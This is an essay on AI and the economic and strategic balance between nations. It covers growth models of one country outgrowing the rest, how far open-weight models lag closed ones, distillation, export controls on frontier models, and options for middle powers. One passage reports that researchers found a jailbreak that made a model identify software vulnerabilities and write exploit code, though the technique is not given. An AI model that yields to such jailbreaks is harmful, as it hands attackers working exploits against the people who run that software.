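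Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. By AGI he means AI that can do people's cognitive work and, through robots, their physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would keep rising, and an early lead would widen. The leader might eventually produce over 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anybody. Davidson calls the argument speculative, and most of his essay is about what might be wrong with it.

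### How the larger economy pulls away

In Davidson's simplest model, countries neither trade nor learn from each other, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its own output. A country's output after t years is then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose k is 0.01 and the two economies start at 2 and 1, so that they grow at first by 2 and 1 percent a year.

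| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6.0 |
| 49 | 100.00 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so the equation must stop applying before then. The smaller economy follows the same path, always 50 years behind, and reaches the larger one's starting size of 2 in year 50. The ratio between them grows because the larger economy's growth keeps speeding up. The gap formula e^(gT) gives the same result when the lag T is fixed and the growth rate g rises. Anything that shortens the lag, such as copying, therefore directly counteracts the widening.

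Davidson thinks one country could end up with nearly everything only if output doubled every couple of years, compared with about every 30 years in recent history. He thinks doubling times of weeks are possible in the long run, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Trade, suppliers and splinter groups

Countries do trade, which changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form an economy three times the size of the American one and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to pull away from the rest.

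Davidson thinks the United States might get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (Eight times a quarter is 200 percent, so he is presumably multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) Eightfold looks too high, since by Angus Maddison's estimates Britain's share rose from about 3 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870. A similar threefold rise would give the United States just over half. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so the argument works better for a bloc than for a single country.

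No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If growth were fast enough, that country would make up the loss in weeks. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate terms that let it pull ahead.

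That reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. If American output fell to a third of its earlier level and foreign output only to a half, a US share of 55 percent would fall to 45 percent. An unequal loss seems quite likely, since Asia supplies most of the world's AI hardware.

A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and all the partners can foresee this. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He also suggests AI might help the members make promises they can't break. This objection seems weaker than the others, because alliances have often formed against an outside rival without their members worrying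 much about who would be next.

### Copying

Davidson takes copying much more seriously. Imitation helped Japan and then China grow faster than the United States for decades, and AI has followed the same pattern. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training techniques American companies had developed. In Davidson's view, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to think. Robots and chips will also be hard to protect, because a foreign buyer can take them apart.

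American companies would also have good reasons to spread the technology themselves. AI that can think is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might direct German workers in a German factory to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. Competing AI companies would want that business. If Washington banned it, they would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese rivals.

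A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to block profitable sales and be poorer for a while. Davidson concludes that it would need more than half of world output, a willingness to accept that loss, and a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this could happen if the United States and its allies restricted AGI in order to outgrow authoritarian states, or if a small group took over the American government in a coup. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90 percent of world output.

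If a country did get that far ahead, it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, mostly in space. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Without such a claim, the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. But if each country took a share of these resources in proportion to its output, claiming them would only preserve the existing lead.

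### Whether secrets leak at human speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that Davidson overestimates copying because leaks happen at human speed. Engineers may need months to take a foreign product apart and work out how to make it. If the leader's research is running 100 times faster than normal, the product will be obsolete before the copy is ready.

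Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks. Today thousands of people know how to train a frontier model, and any of them can change jobs or share what they know. Once AI does the research, he expects few or no people to know the important secrets, and foreign spies won't be able to get hired as researchers because all the researchers will be programs. He thinks that with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

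Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because the copier starts with more clues. He also suspected that spying and hacking have done less to spread technology than ordinary publishing and selling. A supplier such as ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

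Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had such AI. He replied that followers with AI six months behind the leader's would copy faster than people could, but still more slowly than the leader invented. Davidson agreed this was plausible if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, where he thought a six-month lead might be worth having 1,000 times as many researchers. But he thought the burst of software progress might end years before the new industry was built, which would give other countries time to get equally good AI and catch up.

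They therefore disagree mostly about how fast the leader could turn better AI into factories and robots before its lead ran out. In Davidson's example, a single company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. When he first wrote the essay, he expected capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would bring the company to only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that he should have considered the more capable AI that would follow AGI, and that this made faster doubling more plausible.

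Nobody can observe these doubling times yet. The world's stock of AI chips, one of the fastest-growing kinds of capital, doubles about every seven months. Kokotajlo's claim about secrets doesn't describe the present either. In August 2026, Anthropic rated none of its AI research as free of human involvement, so people still know how its models work and could take that knowledge elsewhere.

### How far behind the copies are

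One measure of how fast AI spreads now is how far open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, trail closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its capability index. Its previous estimate was three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

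Four months may be too low an estimate of the gap. Epoch AI says that 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. The scores of individual models are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, with a range from 148 to 159. That range is wider than the 8-point gap.

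Other measures of the lag range from three to ten months. Interconnects AI reports that the lag on Epoch AI's index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1 came out in January 2025. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In spring 2026, open models lagged by roughly eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, compared with four to six months on public tests, probably because developers train on questions much like the public ones.

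These methods measure how long ago the leading models reached the score that trailing models have now, which also makes the lag seem small. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on another index, matching what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points, and nobody could know how long open models would take to reach that score. These comparisons also leave out the models that companies use internally before releasing them.

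Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure also hides differences between tasks. Interconnects AI adds that the usual comparisons run every model in the same simple set-up, although companies train their models to work with particular coding tools. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, but the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese, so open models' lag is a fair approximation of China's.

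Even a ten-month lag is surprisingly short given how few chips China has. If its compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, China will need about 20 months to reach today's American level, which is 7.2 times its own. Chinese models would therefore be about 20 months behind if compute alone determined their quality. This estimate is rough because a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one model, while American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers make up at least half of the expected lag through good engineering and by learning from the leaders.

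### How the knowledge gets out

Much of the recent argument is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two copies of a medium-sized model. It trained one by trial and error on problems with known answers, and the other on answers written by its much larger model R1. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, the second 73 percent, and R1 itself 80 percent. Distillation thus brought the smaller model most of the way to R1's level, but not past it.

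American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result. But a company that sells access to its model necessarily shows customers the model's answers. A developer who relied on distillation alone would always depend on others for the next advance, which fits Lambert's description of open models as in perpetual catch-up.

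Publication has probably mattered more over the longer run. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in an open paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies publish less now. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers for six months, which is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the lag. The leader also learns from what others publish. DeepSeek published an explanation of how it had trained R1, which American developers could use as easily as anyone.

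People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. After 17 years at Google, Wu Yonghui moved to ByteDance in 2025 to lead its basic AI research. But China does not depend on such moves. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

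Theft is the hardest channel to measure, because only the thieves who are caught become known. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with Chinese technology firms. Model weights can also leak without foreign espionage. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but copies were circulating publicly about a week later.

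The measured lag reflects the combined effect of these channels, and we don't know how much each contributes. If a government closed one, the lag would grow only to the extent that the others didn't compensate.

### What a lag of months is worth

A four-month lead is worth less than 1 percent under the gap formula, since at 2 percent growth gT is 0.02 × 1/3, or about 0.0067.

| Growth rate of technology | 4-month lag | 9-month lag | 5-year lag |
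|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.7% ahead | 1.5% ahead | 11% ahead |
| 30% a year | 11% ahead | 25% ahead | 4.5 times as advanced |
| 100% a year | 40% ahead | 112% ahead | 148 times as advanced |

(At a continuous rate of 100 percent, technology improves about 2.7-fold each year.)

At ordinary growth rates, a four-month lead is hardly worth protecting. It starts to matter when growth reaches around 30 percent a year. In Kokotajlo's example, technology progresses 100 times faster than normal, so a six-month lag equals 50 years of ordinary progress. If productivity ordinarily grows 2 percent a year, the leader would be about 2.7 times as productive. The gap in weapons could be much larger, as a comparison of fighter aircraft from 1941 and 1991 suggests.

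But the formula applies to technology in use across an economy, where the lag can differ from the lag in models. Suppose American firms need five years to reorganise around a new kind of model, while Chinese firms get an equally good model four months later but need only four years. China would then be ahead in use by eight months. The right-hand column could therefore matter more than the other two, and the country with the better models might be behind in that column.

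Two countries with equal access to a model can still end up years apart in how well they use it if one has better-organised firms, cheaper electricity or more chips to run it on. A short lag in open-weight models shows that American companies can't easily keep the ability to themselves, but not that everyone else will make good use of it.

### Forecasts of slower change

Most economists who have estimated the effects of AI assume growth rates near the top of that table. The White House paper on a second Great Divergence collects nine estimates. Daron Acemoglu's is the lowest, Goldman Sachs's is in the middle, and the one by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, is much higher. Robin Hanson's estimate, from 2001, is for AI that can do everything people can. The table shows what each would imply for a four-month lead if growth without AI were 2 percent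 a year.

| Estimate | Effect of AI | Resulting growth per year | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Output 0.9–1.6% higher after 10 years | 2.1–2.2% | 0.7% |
| Goldman Sachs | Output 7% higher after 10 years | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Output 20–45% higher after 10 years | 3.8–5.7% | 1.3–1.9% |
| Hanson | Growth of at least 45% a year | 45% | 13% |

Only Hanson's figure implies that a lead of a few months would be valuable to the economy as a whole. The other figures are based on the assumption that AI replaces only part of human labour, so they don't contradict Davidson, who assumes it replaces nearly all of it. But they show how much his argument depends on AGI arriving.

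The White House dismisses the lowest estimates too quickly. It notes that AI investment added 1.3 percent to American output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule them out. But spending on data centres counts as output during construction, whereas Acemoglu estimated what AI would add once firms were using it. A country can spend heavily on data centres that later add less to output than expected.

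Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give the fullest case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate advances in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from adoption, which they expect to take decades. Organisations have to change how they work, and they have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a widely used American tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

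If they are right, a lead in models will leak away long before most of the economy has used it. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals and courts but less so for AI research, where the developers are also the users and have reorganised much of their work around AI within two years. A lead could therefore widen inside the laboratories while making little difference outside them.

The White House paper doesn't settle whether a second Great Divergence is coming. It doesn't cover AGI, although it accepts that AI able to do everything people can would bring "absolutely explosive growth". Its evidence on current AI is mixed. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, though the Chinese state was expected to spend about $56 billion in 2025. But the paper also cites a Microsoft finding that the best Israeli model is only 11 months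 behind the best American one, with models from five other countries in between.

Use is spread even more widely among middle- and high-income countries. The United States accounts for only 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity. On this evidence, present-day AI is most likely to widen the gap between the poorest countries and everyone else, rather than between the United States and China. The paper mentions that poor countries might still get access to AI through mobile phones, which many of them adopted without first having landlines.

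### Concentrated or dispersed

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) examined what would happen if AGI arrived. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios, which they sorted by whether one actor or several develop AGI and by who gains.

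| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences, not as forecasts, and some may be very unlikely. The scenarios are most useful for showing that the number of countries with AGI doesn't decide who benefits. In the first, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but the United States and its allies use it faster and deny their adversaries the chips to run it, so their lead grows. In the "Cold War 2" scenario, the United States and China also try to deny each other resources, but they end up with roughly equal AGI,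 and the American economic and military advantage disappears.

Whether a lead in AI would widen or leak away depends on what a close follower can do, which Pavel and colleagues say is unclear. A country a few months behind may get most of the benefits, or a shortage of chips may stop it from using what it has copied. So far, China has stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, which supports the first possibility for building models. This is much weaker evidence about running millions of AI researchers or factory robots, which would need chips in proportion to their number. *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has had comparatively little rigorous study.

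Governments can act on the prospect of a lead even when its size is uncertain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that states could enter an all-out race if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under Davidson's argument, the leader would also have to keep others from copying it until it passed half of world output.

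*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, an earlier RAND study (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), reported a consensus among the experts it consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, but might do better at building existing AI into its workplaces and weapons. Some would count the efficiency of DeepSeek's models as a major advance. But China's best models are still behind the leading ones, as the experts expected, and its AI Plus programme now aims for a lead in adopting AI, which they thought it could win.

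## What a leading state can do by controlling access to its AI

A country that leads in adopting AI may still depend on another country for its models. OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on computers they control. A customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but never holds a copy of the model.

A rented AI model is easier to withdraw than most earlier technology because it stops working when its owner switches it off. The user keeps the code and analysis the model has already produced but can no longer use it to produce more. By contrast, a machine tool keeps cutting metal after the maker's government bans further exports, at least until it needs parts. The Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before October 2022 kept working after the American controls began, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

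The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) points out that a government with legal authority over a company has authority over its models wherever they run. A data centre in Frankfurt therefore gives German users little protection from US government control if an American company owns the model running there.

How much a user loses when access is cut off depends on the next-best model available. Suppose a laboratory gets 50 percent more done with the best model than with none, and 40 percent more with the best open-weight model. If it loses the best model and has no replacement, its output falls by a third. If it can switch to the open-weight model, its output falls by about 7 percent, and it also loses the time the switch takes. Open-weight models are months behind the best models, so the smaller loss is more realistic for most work.

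### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of approved organisations so that they could find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

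On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was formally a licence requirement. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a private letter from the Commerce Department that required Anthropic to get permission before any foreigner used the models. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as a bank in Singapore.

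National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns that companies could break such an order without anyone opening a chatbot, because their internal software may send requests to the model automatically.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

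The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after the episode was over, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

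Anthropic disputed that this was a reason to withdraw the model. It found that older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese one could also do. But Anthropic is not neutral, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Officials may have feared that a way around one safeguard would lead to ways around others.

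The company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) dates the change to the company's announcement late on 30 June, while other accounts date it to 1 July, when users could log in again.

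The government gained concessions from the episode, but they came from an American company. Anthropic promised it expanded early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and a significant amount of compute. There is no sign that Washington asked any foreign government for anything. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. He thinks officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

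The suspension shows that the United States can cut off the rest of the world in an evening. It is not evidence of power in Robert Dahl's sense, which requires getting another state to do something it would not otherwise have done. The order also hurt the United States. American customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and the order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using either model. A lasting ban by nationality would be worse, because the United States relies heavily on scientists from abroad. Many have become citizens, but the rest would have to work without their employers' best tools.

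### Access for selected partners

A government or company can also give access only to some users. Anthropic had been doing this since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that could use it for defence. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 200, including the US government. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

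Some of the benefit reaches people outside the group. When Glasswing members find a flaw in a widely used program, its maker can issue a fix, and everyone who installs it is safer. This doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as the system that runs its tax office, so foreign governments had good reason to want their own access.

Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries shortly before the suspension. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, reports that they had it for less than two weeks. When the government began to relax the order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners' access when the controls ended. Chatham House's *In the face of growing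 AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

On 26 June OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, about 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The public release was due on 9 July. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it limited the release at the government's request, but it objects to making such a process the long-term default because that would keep the best tools from businesses, people who defend computer networks, and partners abroad. Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe the request as a bar on public release. It may have had nearly that force, since OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models.

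The episode was a warning to other countries about American suppliers in general. *Best of Both Sides*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, reports that the United States told its allies at the G7 that frontier models would be for "trusted partners". The writer infers that Washington can grant or revoke access as it likes, and fears that the United States could ration India's access while China courts it, leaving India independent of neither.

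The Atlantic Council expects the Gulf states to look for a way round such controls, since their state investment funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. But money alone isn't enough, because a Gulf data centre that runs an American model on Nvidia chips depends on Washington for access to both.

### China considers similar restrictions

China's government has been considering limiting overseas access to its own models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports meetings on the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which lasted about a month. According to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, the limits could cover both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed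 punishing theft or leaks of AI technology under national security law and limiting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups. As of early July, nobody outside the government seemed to know whether or when it would act.

Chinese officials have a security motive much like the American one. Two people familiar with the talks said officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, said China would have to face the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous.

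In one respect, China would lose more than the United States by restricting access to its AI. Chinese developers won users around the world by letting anyone download their models, and if the Chinese government stopped this, they would lose their main attraction. The government also couldn't take back the models people already have, which would keep working but fall further behind the most advanced models every month.

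A Chinese ban on sharing its best models would make American controls more effective against other countries. An Indian company that loses access to Claude can now switch to Qwen or GLM. If Beijing closed its best models too, the company would have to use an old version or hope that somebody else published a good one. Each government's restrictions would therefore give the other more influence over third countries.

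Customers can also leave before a supplier cuts them off. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starting on 10 July, after a developer found that it contained code to detect users in China or with links to Chinese AI laboratories. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to prevent distillation and would remove it.

### Three earlier refusals

The United States has withheld important technology from its allies before. In the Second World War it built the atomic bomb with British help. British scientists had worked out early that a bomb was practical, and some of them later worked at Los Alamos. The two governments agreed in 1943 to cooperate and in 1944 to keep cooperating after the war. But in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country.

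Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It had people who knew much of the design, but it had to build reactors and a plutonium plant first, and it tested a bomb only in October 1952. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, after refusing for 12 years, the United States changed the law and resumed cooperation, partly because Sputnik had frightened Americans and partly because Britain now had secrets worth trading. The refusal did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one in 1949 with the help of spies. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had been a member of the British team at Los Alamos, which gave Americans who opposed sharing a valid argument.

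Export limits on encryption failed more clearly. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and in the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could sell it at home, but the versions they exported generally had keys of only 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find one such key by trying possible values on a little over a hundred computers.

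US limits on exporting encryption failed because the mathematics was in textbooks. Any competent programmer in Finland or India could write strong encryption software, and copying it cost nothing. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later exported its source code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, partly because of this foreign competition and partly because it had been losing in court, where judges had treated source code as speech.

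Congress banned exports of the F-22 in 1997 to protect the fighter's stealth technology. Japan badly wanted the aircraft, and no other country had a stealth fighter in service. The ban was still in force when the last F-22 left the factory in December 2011, and that same month Japan chose another American stealth fighter, the F-35. The United States had kept the F-22's technology secret without losing Japan as a customer, though it gave up sales that might have kept the F-22 in production. Meanwhile, China, which was never a possible buyer, developed its own stealth fighter, the J-20.

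These refusals ended differently mainly because some substitutes were harder to make than others. Foreign programmers could replace American encryption in months, and Britain could replace American nuclear help in years. Japan could not replace the F-22 in the time it had, and the United States offered it an aircraft nearly as good.

Many AI methods are public, as encryption methods are, but training a frontier model takes far more chips than most countries own, much as making plutonium for a bomb took reactors. Refusing access should therefore work much better against Denmark than against China. At the moment it doesn't work very well against Denmark either, because Danes can download Chinese models that Denmark could not have built.

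### Whether such controls are worth their cost

The best argument for restricting access is that the models could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that is right, every additional user adds some risk of an attack, and delaying wider access gives programmers time to fix the vulnerabilities. Allies benefit even if they can't use the model, because their hospitals run much the same software as American ones.

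This argument strongly supports checking who the users are, but it gives little reason to sort them by nationality. A German electricity company is no more likely than a Texan one to attack a bank, and it has just as much to protect. Glasswing admits organisations one at a time, so it addresses the danger much better than the June order did.

Controls on access might also slow distillation, so a government that wants to keep its rivals behind for longer has a reason to limit the number of customers. However, the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February suggest that determined copiers get around the rules that honest customers obey.

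Restricting access first costs the companies revenue, which they need to pay for their next models. Anthropic said that it had to recall a product used by "hundreds of millions of people", and that new releases across the industry would essentially halt if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law. The June order also raised the legal question of whether export controls can govern access to a model.

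Distrust may do more damage than the lost sales. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that a government which oversteps in its dealings with AI companies will slow innovation and erode foreign trust in American technology. A customer who has lost a service once will plan for the next time, even if the interruption lasted only 19 days. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious fallback, and they are cheap enough that some American companies use them too. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads, so cutting off friendly countries seems a bad use of it.

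A threat to cut off supplies can work as a bargaining tool, at least for a time. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 won it an American concession within weeks. But by December the United States was organising Pax Silica to make its partners less dependent on Chinese minerals. An American threat to withhold AI would probably work in a similar way, but customers could switch suppliers faster if a good enough alternative existed. New mines take years to open, whereas a company can move much of its work to another model in weeks.

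### What middle powers can do

A middle power is a state with real resources and influence but no frontier AI industry to match those of the United States and China. Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that the right strategy for such a state depends on how fast the best AI improves and on how far ahead it is of open-source or other cheap alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium".

These give four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. More compute keeps producing much better models, American companies find ways to stop distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. It then has the means and the motive to restrict access. Allied governments might get special arrangements, but the public in most countries could not use the most powerful systems. The Carnegie paper describes the events of June 2026 as the beginnings of this world.

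Their other scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". In "Tiered Access", the best models are well ahead but improve slowly, so countries that get access later are at a disadvantage but have time to negotiate. In "Transform or Die", progress is fast and there are good alternatives to the best models. Everyone could then get powerful AI, and countries that were slow to reorganise around it would suffer. In "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slow and the alternatives are good, so the advantage should go to the country that uses ordinary AI most widely, as Jeffrey Ding's theory predicts.

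If the cheap alternatives always trail by the same number of months, then by the gap formula the best models are further ahead when technology improves faster. Fast progress therefore tends to produce a large premium unless copying also gets faster. Today's models seem closest to the case of fast progress with a modest premium for most work, but governments already act as if the premium in cybersecurity were large.

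Governments have tried or proposed several responses:

- **Find a chokepoint.** A country can try to become a supplier that the United States can't easily replace, as the Netherlands is through ASML.
- **Build a frontier model.** Leicht had preferred other strategies, but he now argues that a country which wants real independence has to compete at the frontier. He has put the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years.
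- **Share the cost.** The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposed in February 2026 that the EU start a group with countries such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan. It would look for new approaches to AI as well as pool money.
- **Become a valuable customer.** Forethought suggests that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, use AI so widely that companies can't afford to lose them, and buy shares in the companies.

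The Carnegie paper argues that supply-chain leverage is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in the dangerous ones. That is probably right, but such leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, American companies would still have their existing chips and might not notice a shortage for a year or more. The US government, by contrast, can cut off access to a model the same day. Supply-chain leverage is therefore a better defence against a permanent cut-off than against a short one during a cyberattack.

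Having their own frontier model would protect other countries against both, if it worked. Leicht's figure for the cost comes to $125 billion a year, about an eighth of everything the United States spends on R&D. A large group of rich countries could afford that, but they have little record of success in building such models. In 2024 the United States and China released 73 leading models and the rest of the world 13. The group would also need American-designed chips, at least at first, so Washington could obstruct the project before it produced anything.

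Forethought's bargain is cheaper but less secure. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, and a contract with a foreign government would presumably not have prevented this. Large foreign customers and data centres can, however, give the company a stronger reason to argue with Washington and make a long suspension more expensive for the American economy.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice. A ministry can keep some of that freedom at little expense by writing software that works with more than one company's model and storing a tested open-weight model on its own computers. It would not have the best AI in the world, but it could keep working the day after a leading state cut off access.

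The Carnegie paper also advises governments to keep their options open while they learn which scenario is coming, but warns against waiting for certainty. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew that the world's AI companies would depend on its factories.

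## Whether a very large lead makes war and abuse of power more likely

Cutting off another country's access to AI models is a limited use of power. A state with a much larger lead might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage big enough to let its holder dominate the world. No state has ever had one. The closest precedent is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from the first American test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949.

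### Four years alone with the bomb

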